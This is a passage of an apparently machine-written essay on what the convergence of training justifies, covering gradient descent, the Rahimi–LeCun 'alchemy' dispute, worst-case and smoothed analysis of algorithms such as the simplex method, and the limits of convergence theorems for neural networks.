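# Whether convergence justifies a learning method, and what unconstrained optimisation can guarantee

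## What convergence means and why it is disputed as a standard

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples. An engineer supplies the examples and a formula, called the model, which contains adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. In a process called training, an algorithm sets the parameters so that the model fits the examples. A neural network is a model that passes its input through layers of simple functions. The largest have billions of parameters or more.

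Engineers often report that training "converged", meaning that some quantity settled towards a limit. Convergence and good test scores are often the main reasons for accepting a learned method. Theoretical computer scientists usually want a proof that an algorithm does what its designer claims on every permitted input. How far convergence justifies a method depends first on which quantity settled, and reports often omit this.

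### Gradient descent by hand

The loss, or objective, is a number that measures how badly the model fits the examples, and training tries to make it small. Take a model with one parameter w that predicts w·x from an input x. There are two examples: for x = 1 the right answer is 1, and for x = 2 it is 4. With the average squared error as the loss,

f(w) = ½[(w − 1)² + (2w − 4)²].

No value of w fits both examples. The loss is lowest at w = 1.8, where it equals 0.4.

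The gradient is the slope of the loss. With many parameters it is a list of slopes, one for each; here it is the single number 5w − 9. Gradient descent, which Cauchy published in 1847, moves the parameters a short way downhill by subtracting the gradient times a step size (the "learning rate"). If w starts at 0, the loss is 8.5 and the gradient is −9. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 0.9 and lowers the loss to about 2.4. The next step moves w to 1.35 and lowers the loss to about 0.9. Every step halves the remaining distance to 1.8.

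With a billion examples, each such step requires a billion calculations. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one randomly chosen example, or a small batch, so each step takes a tiny fraction of the computation. From w = 0, the example with x = 1 would move w to 0.2 and the example with x = 2 would move it to 1.6; the average of the two is the full step to 0.9. These single-example steps are noisy. At w = 1.8 the full gradient is zero, but the gradient of each single example is not, so the next stochastic step moves w to 1.64 or 1.96. With a fixed step size, SGD keeps jittering around the minimum. Most networks today are trained with descendants of SGD such as Adam and AdamW, which adjust the step for each parameter.

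### Four things that can converge

People use "converged" for at least four events: the loss stops falling, the gradient tends to zero, the parameters settle at fixed values, or the loss reaches its global minimum, the lowest value any parameters give. All four happen together in the example with step size 0.1, but small changes to the example can make some happen without the others.

| Run of gradient descent | Loss settles | Gradient tends to zero | Parameters settle | Loss reaches global minimum |
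|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above, step size 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The same example, step size 0.4 | yes, at 8.5 | no | no | no |
| f(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)), step size 1 | yes, towards 0 | yes | no | approaches it, never attains it |
| f(w) = 3w⁴ − 16w³ + 18w² + 27, from w = 0.5, step size 0.01 | yes, towards 27 | yes | yes, towards 0 | no: w = 3 gives 0 |

With step size 0.4, w jumps between 0 and 3.6 forever. The loss is 8.5 at both points, so the loss curve is flat at more than twenty times the minimum. *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026), a tutorial by the optimisation researcher Mark Schmidt at ICML, one of the field's main conferences, gives the general rule. Gradient descent is certain to lower the loss when the step size is below 2/L, where L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. Here L is 5, so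 the limit is 0.4, exactly the step size used.

The logarithmic loss in the third row is a standard loss for classifiers, reduced to a single example. A larger w always gives a lower loss, so w grows without limit while the loss and the gradient shrink towards zero. In the last row, gradient descent settles in the nearer of two valleys at a stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient is zero. A stationary point may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle (lowest in one direction and highest in another), and even a minimum may be the lowest point only in its own valley.

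The same separations appear in less contrived training runs. *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) describes a regression whose model has kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The algorithm cut the step size whenever the loss rose. Over the last 1,000 steps, the loss stayed the same to twelve decimal places while the size of the weights kept oscillating between two bands. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, followed the paths of networks in training and found that when the loss had apparently converged, the weights were still making large movements through flat regions and had not arrived at a stationary point. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, start from recent findings that the weights of deep networks under SGD often oscillate indefinitely. Weights can also fail to settle without noise. *Understanding the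 unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) reports that plain gradient descent can keep lowering the loss in the long run even when its step size is too large for it to settle at nearby stationary points.

A flat loss curve can also mislead even when the minimum is known. *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum*, a programming notebook, fits the product of two matrices to a target matrix that the product can match exactly, so the lowest possible loss is zero. The target matrix is badly conditioned, meaning it stretches some directions about 100,000 times more than others. Gradient descent and Adam, each with four step sizes, ran for 3,000 steps. The loss fell by a few orders of magnitude and then stalled above zero. More data did not help, and the notebook attributes the stall to the optimisation, not the sample. After 3,000 steps, progress may have stopped or only become very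 slow, and the loss curve alone cannot show which.

A proof of convergence requires an explicit criterion. A common one, which Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) give in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, is the average gap between the loss during training and the loss at the best parameters. For neural network losses, the usual theorems establish less, typically that the gradient tends to zero.

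Exact convergence may also be unnecessary. Schmidt points out in the ICML tutorial that someone who measures test error to two decimal places may not need a solution accurate to ten. A small fixed step size that brings the gradient close to zero is then good enough, and an engineer can reasonably stop the run even though it has not strictly converged.

### Requirements that the loss leaves out

All the problems so far are unconstrained, which means the parameters can take any values and the only aim is a low loss. A constraint is a condition that a solution must meet whatever its loss. A solution that meets all the constraints is called feasible.

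Suppose that in the two-example problem the prediction for x = 2 must never exceed 3, perhaps because a higher dose or voltage would be dangerous. Then w must not exceed 1.5. The unconstrained minimum at w = 1.8 predicts 3.6, so it is infeasible. The best feasible choice is w = 1.5, with a loss of 0.625 instead of 0.4. Gradient descent with step size 0.1 starts at w = 0, which is feasible but fits the data badly, and converges in all four senses to the infeasible w = 1.8. The optimisation worked correctly, but the limit on the prediction was not part of the problem it solved.

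### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won a test-of-time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Rahimi charged in his acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. His complaint, according to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a post on a blog by theoretical computer scientists, was that the field relies more and more on tricks that work well in practice but that researchers understand poorly. Awesome Capital's *AI researchers allege that machine learning is alchemy* (2018), a repost of press coverage, reports that the audience applauded for 40 seconds.

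Live Science's *Google AI Expert* quotes Rahimi crediting alchemists with metallurgy, medicines, dyes and glass, and adding that they also believed in leeches and in turning base metals into gold. This mixture gives the analogy its force, because practitioners who keep whatever seems to work will collect both sound and useless techniques and be unable to tell them apart. Rahimi reported that many machine learning algorithms likewise had features that did nothing, and that many improved when he and his colleagues removed features.

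He wrote that "alchemy is fine" for a photo-sharing service, but he wanted "rigorous, reliable, verifiable knowledge" for systems that govern health care and civil debate. A wrong tag does little harm and the photograph's owner can see it, whereas a systematic error in medical software may harm many patients before anyone notices.

The remedies were modest. In 2018 he and three co-authors presented a workshop paper on rigour in experiments, *Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018). According to Live Science, they proposed that researchers remove parts of an algorithm one at a time to learn which matter (an ablation study) and run basic "sanity tests" on the results. MindBlog (2018), which reprints part of a *Science* article on the talk, adds "sliced analysis", or breaking performance down to see whether a gain in one area hides a loss in another. None of these experiments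 requires a convergence theorem.

Batch normalisation, an operation that rescales the signals between layers, is a weaker example of alchemy than it looks. Critics often cite it as a trick that researchers stumbled on, but according to course notes from the University of Toronto, its inventors engineered it from principles that were already well understood, and many critics overlooked the explanation.

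Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics, because theorists prefer simple phenomena until a complicated one becomes important in practice. He likened blaming engineers for missing theory to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

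LeCun's most serious argument was historical. Neural networks have non-convex losses, which roughly means that the loss surface can have many separate valleys, so they had no guarantees of convergence. He wrote that they worked anyway, but the field still abandoned them for over ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared choosing methods because one can prove things about them to looking for lost car keys under the street light when one dropped them somewhere else. If LeCun is right about the history, the field lost a decade of work on what became its most successful method because it demanded proof. However, he was a participant and gives no evidence about causes, and neural networks also needed faster hardware and larger datasets to succeed, which earlier researchers did not have.

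Windows on Theory notes that Jack Edmonds, who helped give theoretical computer science its standard of an efficient algorithm, warned in the same paper against letting "any rigid criterion" hold back practical algorithms. The post also defends starting with the cases that are easiest to analyse when the aim is to understand a subject and no practical solution is needed immediately.

Rahimi's *Response to Yann LeCun* narrowed the disagreement. He agreed that alchemical approaches are important and said the problem was teaching, because newcomers are shown whole working systems and no small building blocks. He wanted rigour in the form of "simple experiments, simple theorems". LeCun accepted the point about teaching, according to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, but doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. For comparison, the equations of fluid flow also have no general closed-form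 solution.

Optimisation methods have since provided evidence for both men. Schmidt lists Adam and AdamW among the methods that are changing the world and whose "proof is missing". Reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times, and according to the final review, earlier versions lacked theoretical justification. ICLR (2025), another major conference, gave the original Adam paper its own test-of-time award. A rule of "no theorem, no publication" would have excluded some of the most useful tools in the field. But the ICML tutorial also describes a large literature of proposed improvements to Adam, most of which failed outside the papers that introduced them. In one 2024 competition for methods that need no manual tuning, only one entry beat the AdamW baseline, and that entry was AdamW with different step sizes. This is close to what we would expect from Rahimi's analogy, with some good techniques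 and many others that only careful comparison can weed out.

### Three kinds of rigour

Much of the quarrel arises because the men had different kinds of rigour in mind. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds in the 2026 paper *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Conceptual rigour is clarity about terms and assumptions. Epistemic rigour is the standard for gaining knowledge, through proofs, testable hypotheses and controlled experiments. Operational rigour is reliable performance in use, which engineers achieve through testing, monitoring and robust design.

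Convergence bears on conceptual, epistemic and operational rigour. Stating which quantity settled is a matter of conceptual rigour. A convergence theorem contributes to epistemic rigour, though Nguyen gives it a limited role, in which results in simple settings motivate the use of gradient methods on the far more complicated losses of neural networks. A flat loss curve from one training run is operational evidence that the run was stable.

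In aeronautics, operational rigour works within a theory that engineers understand. In AI, Nguyen writes, it "substitutes" for prior understanding. LeCun defends that substitution as a way to invent things, and Rahimi, who called alchemical work important, hardly objects. They disagree about whether good performance can still substitute for understanding once a system makes decisions in a hospital. LeCun's examples of telescopes and steam engines concern invention, and his reply does not address Rahimi's distinction between low and high stakes. Doctors use treatments whose mechanisms nobody fully knows, relying on controlled trials to make up for the gap. A defender of LeCun could cite this practice, but a trial is much closer to Rahimi's sanity tests than to a report that training converged.

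Nguyen himself reverses the usual priority for alignment, the task of making AI systems act on the values that people intend. Alignment concerns what a system must *not* do, and a good benchmark score is poor evidence that the system won't do it. The same reasoning applies to the constraint w ≤ 1.5, because a prohibition is a constraint, and a model can break one and still have a low average loss.

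Theory has advanced since 2017. Simon (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argues that a "mechanics" of learning is emerging, with quantitative predictions that experiments can refute. If this mechanics succeeds, it will supply much of the understanding that Rahimi found lacking. But its predictions mainly concern coarse statistics of training, and correctly predicting the average loss would still not bound what a trained network does on a particular input.

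### Questions that remain after "it converged"

Someone who learns only that training converged still has to ask:

1. What standard of proof does the intended use call for?
2. Which quantity settled, and at what kind of point?
3. Does the training objective enforce the requirements, or does it only make breaking them costly?
4. Would an established algorithm do as well or better on the same problem?
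5. Does the performance carry over to new data, and does a second training run reproduce it?
6. How often, and how badly, can the trained model break a constraint?
7. Can a separate check or a fallback algorithm carry a guarantee that the model cannot?
8. What can anyone certify about a language model when nobody can write its requirements as formulas?
9. For which uses is convergence enough, and what else must a developer show for the rest?

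## Deciding what standard of proof to ask for

A claim about an algorithm covers both what the algorithm achieves and for which inputs. Reports on learned methods often give a test score but describe the inputs only vaguely. Theoretical computer scientists define both before they prove anything. They have also relied for decades on methods they could not fully explain, and those cases help show when a weaker claim is enough.

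### What a theorem about an algorithm covers

Kidney exchange programmes arrange swaps between patients whose donors are incompatible. The possible swaps can be drawn as a graph, with a point (a vertex) for each patient-donor pair and a line (an edge) between any two pairs that could swap. A matching is a set of edges that share no vertices, and the programmes look for the largest one.

A greedy matching algorithm goes through the edges of a graph and takes each one that shares no vertex with an edge already taken. On four vertices in a row, a–b–c–d, it may take the middle edge first and stop with one edge, although a–b and c–d would give two. But it always finds at least half the maximum number. Every edge of a largest matching shares a vertex with some edge the algorithm took, because otherwise the algorithm would have taken it too, and each edge taken can touch at most two edges of that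 matching. This argument covers every graph, including those that are never tested.

A full theorem about the greedy algorithm has four parts. Correctness means that the output is always a valid matching. The running time is the number of steps as a function of the input size, here roughly proportional to the number of edges. The approximation ratio of one half means that the output is always at least half as good as the best possible matching. The fourth part is the set of inputs the theorem covers, here all finite graphs. Theorists mainly distinguish polynomial running times, such as n³, from exponential ones, such as 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

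The set of inputs is easy to overlook. Exact matching algorithls look for an augmenting path, which starts and ends at unmatched vertices and alternates between edges outside and inside the current matching. If the greedy algorithm has taken b–c, then a–b–c–d is such a path, and replacing b–c with a–b and c–d gives two swaps instead of one. When no augmenting path exists, the matching is as large as possible. A simple search finds these paths in bipartite graphs, where the vertices form two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. As Abdulaziz (2024) explains in *A Formal Correctness Proof of Edmonds' Blossom Shrinking Algorithm*, cycles of odd length can make this search fail in general graphs, and the obvious repair takes exponential time. In 1965, Jack Edmonds found an efficient repair that shrinks each odd cycle to a single vertex. Testing the simple search only on bipartite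 graphs would not have revealed the problem with odd cycles.

Proving one property of an algorithm does not prove the others. *IsaGraphLib* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2026) presents more than thirty graph algorithms with computer-checked proofs. For each algorithm, it lists which of four properties the proofs cover: termination, correctness, optimality or a guaranteed ratio. The four do not include running time, so an algorithm can be proved to return the best answer and still be too slow to use.

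### When someone chooses the input

A worst-case guarantee is a proven statement that holds for every input in a stated set. According to Roughgarden in *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, its practical advantage is that users don't need to know which inputs matter in their application.

The guarantee matters most when somebody wants the program to fail. Suppose a program fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding a failure, so the program will almost certainly pass. If ordinary use is equally random, the flaw may never matter. Random testing can show that failures are rare, but an attacker who works out a bad input can send it every time.

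Cryptography is the standard example. *From Art to Science* (2018), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, notes that even cryptographic proofs rest on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. It adds that designers of widely used systems such as the AES cipher gave up some formal proof for speed and rely on extensive testing.

Roughgarden calls the assumption of a hostile input "rather paranoid and incoherent" outside cryptography. That is fair for scheduling trains, but spammers and fraudsters choose their inputs to get past the filters that learn to stop them, just as attackers choose inputs to break a cipher.

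### The simplex method

Linear programming means maximising a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on labour and materials. The feasible solutions form a solid with flat faces, and when a best solution exists, there is usually one at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better one. It stops when no neighbouring corner is better, and the corner it has reached is then optimal among all feasible solutions. When several neighbours are better, a pivot rule determines which one to move to.

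In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which this walk is extremely long. The version with two variables is to maximise x₂ subject to

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and ¼x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 − ¼x₁.

The four corners are (0, 0), (1, ¼), (1, ¾) and (0, 1). The best corner, (0, 1), is next to the starting corner, (0, 0). But a rule that gives priority to the lowest-numbered variable visits (1, ¼) and then (1, ¾) before reaching (0, 1). Each extra variable doubles the number of corners, and the walk still visits all of them. With 100 variables, it takes about 10³⁰ steps.

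In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, and the method routinely handles millions of variables. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves every linear program in polynomial time, but it turned out to be much slower on real problems. Anyone choosing between the two by their worst cases would have picked the one that was slower in practice. Interior-point methods, which followed in 1984, have a polynomial worst case and are also fast on real problems.

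Spielman and Teng (2004), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, which they first presented in 2001, offered an explanation of the simplex method's speed. Write T(x) for the running time on input x, g for random noise from a bell curve, and σ for the size of the noise relative to the data. Three ways to summarise the running time are then:

- worst case: the maximum of T(x) over all inputs x;
- average case: the mean of T(x) over randomly drawn inputs;
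- smoothed case: the maximum over all x of the mean of T(x + σg) over the noise.

In the smoothed case, an adversary picks the problem, and then random noise of size σ changes every number in it. Setting σ = 0 gives the worst case, and a very large σ gives the average case because the noise outweighs the original numbers. Spielman and Teng proved that the smoothed running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ. Intuitively, a walk is long if it passes many almost flat corners, because each step around such a corner makes little progress. Random noise makes these corners unlikely, so even a problem carefully built to be slow stops being slow once its last digits change.

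A polynomial bound can still be enormous. The original bound, quoted in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025), grows as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints. With 100 constraints, the last factor alone is 10¹⁷², far more than the 10³⁰ steps of the bad example. After two decades of improvements by several groups, Bach and Huiberts reduced the bound to σ^(−1/2)·d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4) steps, up to a constant factor, which is much closer to the number of steps users see in practice.

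The assumptions are harder to repair. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, compare them with real linear programs and find three mismatches:

- In most practical problems fewer than 0.1% of the entries in the constraint table are non-zero, but the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise leaves the zeros alone, the Klee–Minty walk stays exponentially long under a standard pivot rule.
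- The theorem gives better bounds for noisier data, whereas software manuals recommend entering data as precisely as possible.
- The theorem treats the error in each entry as independent. In a well-known test problem, independent changes of 0.1% make the old solution miss one requirement by 150% on average.

Bach and colleagues instead model what the software does. Commercial solvers add small random amounts to the limits or costs, and they accept a solution that breaks a constraint by up to about a millionth. Under these conditions, and with sensibly scaled data, Bach and colleagues prove a polynomial expected running time without adding noise to the constraint table. They still assume exact arithmetic and a pivot rule that theorists favour for its convenience. Although few users have had reason to mind, the explanation of the simplex method's speed therefore remains incomplete nearly eighty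 years after Dantzig.

The case for patience with the simplex method does not carry over to learned methods, because the simplex method lacked a good theory only of its speed. When it fails, it runs for too long, and the user can see this and stop it. Apart from rounding errors, it does not return a bad solution as optimal. A learned model usually answers quickly, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one.

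### An algorithm that waited 44 years for its proof

The Micali–Vazirani algorithm, which Silvio Micali and Vijay Vazirani published in 1980 as doctoral students, finds a largest matching in any graph with n vertices and m edges in about m√n steps. According to Vazirani (2024), in *A Theory of Alternating Paths and Blossoms*, the 1980 paper described the algorithm completely and without errors but did not attempt to prove its correctness and speed.

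The proof he published in 1994 was wrong. In one theorem he claimed that every vertex of a certain kind has a "base", a special vertex through which the relevant paths run, but some of these vertices have none. The argument was also circular, because he defined bases using facts about structures called blossoms, which he could not define without bases. The 2024 proof avoids this circularity by treating the simplest vertices first and building up from there. The journal received it in December 2020 and accepted it in March 2024, after several rounds of revision.

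Bullinger (2024), in *Is Persistence an Anachronism?*, celebrated the result as a triumph of patience. Some readers objected that nobody had retracted the 1994 proof, and that outsiders could not have known what insiders knew about its errors. Others disputed Bullinger's claim that the algorithm is still the fastest, since methods based on matrix multiplication have better bounds on dense graphs. Vazirani acknowledges those bounds but considers the gain too small to matter much in practice.

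Peer review missed the errors of 1994, so published proofs vary in reliability. Proof assistants, programs that check every logical step, set a stricter standard. When Abdulaziz used one to verify Edmonds' slower algorithm, he had to supply cases that textbooks had skipped for decades. The formal proof in the library by Abdulaziz and colleagues is more than 10,000 lines long. The library does not include the Micali–Vazirani algorithm.

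A week after Bullinger's post, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asked on the same blog whether the focus on proofs holds the field back. He observed that the algorithm is no faster now that it has a proof, and asked whether it would have been better to keep it unpublished until it had one. He also wondered whether insisting on proof makes theorists less relevant at a time when machine learning works well with little formal explanation.

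Many readers replied that we know a statement is true by proving it, and some added that working out a proof brings understanding. Fortnow agreed that understanding is the goal but said that proofs are only a small part of it. A reader who knew statistical physics gave evidence for both sides. Physicists had used mathematically dubious methods to predict how certain random logic puzzles behave, and theorists later proved many of the predictions. However, some early uses of the same methods gave provably wrong answers.

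The most useful reply compared computer science with physics. Physicists can often rely on an experiment to test a prediction. Computer scientists often want to know the worst that an adversary could do, and experiments are a poor guide to that. This difference explains why proof matters so much for ciphers. It also implies that proof matters less where there is no adversary and experiments resemble real use.

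Fortnow was asking what researchers should publish, and on that point the history supports him. For 44 years people could study a correct algorithm that a strict rule would have kept unpublished. They could also check each result by running Edmonds' search on the finished matching. If the search finds no augmenting path, no larger matching exists, whether or not the general proof is sound. Few learned models produce answers that are so easy to check.

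### Guarantees for realistic inputs

Roughgarden proposes describing the inputs that occur in practice and proving guarantees for those. His clearest example is the cache, a small fast memory that holds copies of pages from a large slow one. When the cache is full and the program needs another page, a policy determines which page to discard. For every deterministic policy, there is some sequence of requests in which every requested page is missing from the cache. Judged by their worst cases, these policies are all equally bad, although engineers know it is usually best to discard the page that has gone unused longest.

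Real programs tend to ask again for pages they used recently. A model can capture this by fixing a function f and allowing only sequences in which any w consecutive requests involve at most f(w) different pages. Susanne Albers and colleagues proved that, for every f in a broad class and every cache size, discarding the least recently used page gives the lowest possible worst-case miss rate. Discarding the page that arrived first does not always achieve this. Under one realistic choice of f, a cache with room for 10,000 pages never misses more than 1% of requests. An engineer can check the assumption against a log of past requests.

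Some assumptions are harder to check. Grouping data points into clusters is hard in the worst case, but several versions of the problem become easy if multiplying each distance by its own factor between 1 and 2 never changes the best grouping. This explains the slogan that clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter, because data without clear groups have no useful answer anyway. But there is no easy way to tell whether a particular dataset is this stable, so anyone who applies the theorem is relying on a plausible assumption about their data.

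Assumptions about random data can be even more fragile. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people know each other, and then all the members of a chosen group are introduced to one another. If the group is large enough, its members will almost certainly have the most acquaintances, so an algorithm can find them by counting. An adversary could then delete acquaintances between members and outsiders until the members have no more than anyone else. These deletions make the group more distinct, but counting no longer finds it. The algorithm was correctly guaranteed to succeed with high probability, but that guarantee depended on a detail of how the data were randomly generated.

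Roughgarden considers neural networks the most urgent case for this kind of analysis. Researchers had dismissed the problem of training them as intractable, but simple descent methods then solved it repeatedly.

### What theory rules out for training

The pessimism had a basis in theorems. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, which appeared in full in 1992, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with any number of inputs and three units. Two units read the inputs and the third combines their outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights classify a given list of examples correctly is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would yield one for thousands of others, such as scheduling and route planning, for which decades of search have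 found none.

If no such algorithm exists, as most theorists believe, then no efficient training method can find a perfect fit for this network on every dataset that has one. The proof uses specially constructed datasets, so the theorem does not show that typical ones are hard. It also covers only perfect fits, and only a network fixed in advance, whereas engineers can choose a bigger one. A network with roughly one unit per example can memorise its data, and Blum and Rivest gave a case in which a richer representation makes a hard training problem easy. Modern networks often have more parameters than examples, which puts them far from the three-unit case.

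A newer theorem, from *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2021) by John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani, applies to gradient descent itself. The task is to find a point where gradient descent on a smooth function of two variables on a square would stop, either because the gradient is nearly zero or because the next step would leave the square. Such a point always exists for two reasons. A search that keeps going downhill must end somewhere, and a path that never branches must have a second end. Many other problems have solutions for both reasons, and the paper proves that finding the stopping point is as hard as any of them. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the hardest of these problems, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

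The difficulty comes from the accuracy required, because "polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of digits. On a smooth loss, gradient descent needs at most about 1/ε² steps, up to a constant factor, to make the gradient smaller than ε, so each further digit can multiply the work by 100. Two digits may take only 10,000 steps, but ten may take 10²⁰, which is impractical. The theorem suggests that no cleverer method avoids this growth for all smooth functions. This doesn't matter to an engineer who needs only two digits, and the theorem doesn't cover losses with helpful special structure. Even a fast method would not guarantee that the stopping point is a good solution.

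Both theorems limit what anyone can promise about training on every possible problem. If a developer claims that a training method always finds the best network quickly, the claim must depend on an assumption about the data or the network, and a reviewer should ask what it is. Neither theorem rules out proving something about a network that has already been trained.

### Choosing among four kinds of claim

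Suppose the model from the first section, which predicts w·x, outputs a dose that must never exceed 3. A developer could use any of four claims to argue that the model meets this requirement.

| Kind of claim | Example | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|
| For every input in a stated set | The program cuts every dose above 3 down to 3, whatever the weights and whoever the patient | The running program differs from the one in the proof |
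| With a stated probability (statistical guarantee) | With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of patients from the sampled population would get more than 3 | The patients change |
| For one trained model on a stated region (verification) | With w = 1.4, every x from 0 to 2 gives at most 2.8 | Someone retrains the model, or x exceeds 2 |
| On the tested sample only | None of the 1,000 test patients got more than 3 | A new patient arrives |

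The choice depends mainly on who controls the inputs and on what a failure would cost:

1. Write down each requirement separately, with the inputs for which it must hold. One system may need different standards for different requirements. Users of the simplex method rely on a proof for the correctness of its answers and on experience for its speed.
2. Find out whether anyone would gain from a failure and can influence the input. If so, ask for a claim about every input that this person could send. Verification of the trained model is enough if the region covers all those inputs and somebody repeats it after each retraining.
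3. Consider the cost of a single failure. If it could kill someone or cause other damage that nobody can undo, the same standard applies without any attacker. A failure rate of 0.3% among a million patients would still allow 3,000 overdoses. Where nobody can prove the requirement for the model, a simpler component such as the cap in the table may have to guarantee it.
4. If single failures are tolerable but many of them add up, as with unnecessary follow-up tests in a hospital, ask for a statistical guarantee. Someone must then keep checking that new cases still resemble the sampled ones.
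5. If failures are cheap, visible and easy to reverse, as with a bad song recommendation, good results on a test sample are enough.

A strict standard can also do harm. If patients are dying for lack of a treatment, using a tool with a small, measured failure rate may save more of them than waiting ten years for a proof. A developer who makes this argument for a learned method needs to measure its failure rate and compare it with what happens without the method.

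## Checking whether training has converged, and to what

The usual convergence theorems for neural networks guarantee only a small gradient, which does not imply that the loss is near its minimum. The standard proof for gradient descent is only a few lines long, and real training runs violate its assumptions in several ways.

### What the standard theorem guarantees

Suppose the gradient of the loss f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that between any two points it changes by at most L times the distance between them. The loss then rises above its tangent no faster than a parabola of curvature L. For a step from w to v,

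f(v) ≤ f(w) + ∇f(w)·(v − w) + (L/2)‖v − w‖²,

where ∇f is the gradient and ‖ ‖ denotes length. Gradient descent with step size η moves to v = w − η∇f(w), so

f(v) ≤ f(w) − η(1 − Lη/2)‖∇f(w)‖².

The bracket is positive when η is below 2/L, the limit given in the first section. With η = 1/L the bracket equals ½, so each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2L). In that section's two-example problem, L is 5 and the gradient at w = 0 is −9, so a step with η = 0.2 must lower the loss by at least 81/10 = 8.1. The loss falls from 8.5 to 0.4, which is exactly 8.1.

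If the loss starts at f₀ and can never go below f*, the reductions over T steps add up to at most f₀ − f*. The smallest of them is no larger than their average, which gives

smallest ‖∇f‖² in T steps ≤ 2L(f₀ − f*)/T.

With L = 100, f₀ − f* = 2 and T = 40,000, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the gradient had a length of at most 0.1 at some step. Guaranteeing half that length takes four times as many steps.

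None of this shows that the loss is near its minimum. For example, f₀ − f* is again 2 if gradient descent starts at w = 0 on f(w) = 1 + cos w. The gradient there is zero, so the bound holds, but gradient descent never moves and the loss stays at its maximum. Starting slightly to one side would eventually lead to a minimum. On other functions, that minimum could be only a local one, as in the quartic example in the first section, where descent ended at a loss of 27.

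Convex losses, by contrast, have no separate valleys. Ye (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, shows that any stationary point of the standard logistic classification loss is a global minimiser. For any convex loss, the gap between the current loss and its minimum is at most the gradient's length times the distance to the best parameters. For example, a gradient of length 0.1 at a distance of 5 leaves a gap of at most 0.5. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so this bound does not apply to them.

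Noise makes the guarantee weaker. Suppose each stochastic gradient is right on average and has variance σ². For step sizes up to 1/L, the average squared gradient over T steps is then at most, in expectation,

2(f₀ − f*)/(ηT) + Lησ².

A longer run shrinks the first term but not the second, so with a fixed step size the bound can't fall below the second term. A smaller step size lowers that limit but slows the descent. With the step size that best balances the two, the squared gradient falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T. In the numerical example with σ² = 1, guaranteeing a value of 0.01 takes 16 million steps instead of 40,000.

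### Where practice leaves the assumptions

Neural networks multiply weights together, which is enough to rule out a single L that bounds the loss's curvature everywhere. For example, a network with two weights a and b that should output 1 for the input 1 has the loss ½(ab − 1)². The curvature of this loss in the direction of a is b², which grows without limit as b grows.

*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) replaces L with a quantity that grows with the size of the weights. It proves that the smallest squared gradient still tends to zero if the step size is small enough for the current weights and loss. The result holds for feedforward networks of any width and depth, with any data and any starting point. It requires the full gradient at each step and smooth activation functions (the simple functions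 inside each layer). The smoothness requirement excludes the popular ReLU, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero.

The guaranteed rate is slow. With k layers, the bound on the squared gradient falls as 1/T^(1/k) after T steps, so for ten layers, reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps. Real networks train much faster, although Mu and Klabjan's experiments with image classifiers also showed slower convergence in deeper networks. The stationary point may also lie at infinity, in which case the weights never converge.

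Stronger theorems prove convergence to a global minimum for extremely wide networks. In most of these theorems, the weights hardly move from their starting values, so the network behaves almost like a linear model. Mu and Klabjan point out that practical networks change their weights substantially as they learn, and that the wide-network theorems do not explain how those networks train.

### Training at the edge of stability

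Engineers rarely know L and choose the step size by trial. Whether a step size is too large depends on the curvature. On the parabola ½sx², which has curvature s, gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηs at every step. If s exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. With η = 0.01, the threshold is a curvature of 200. At a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 100 steps x is almost 14,000 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

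With many parameters, the relevant number is the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. Theory suggests that training should work only while the sharpness stays below 2/η. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, show what happens instead when gradient descent trains an image classifier with a step size of 0.01:

1. The sharpness rises and reaches 200 at about step 2,900.
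2. The weights begin to bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the bounces grow until the loss goes up.
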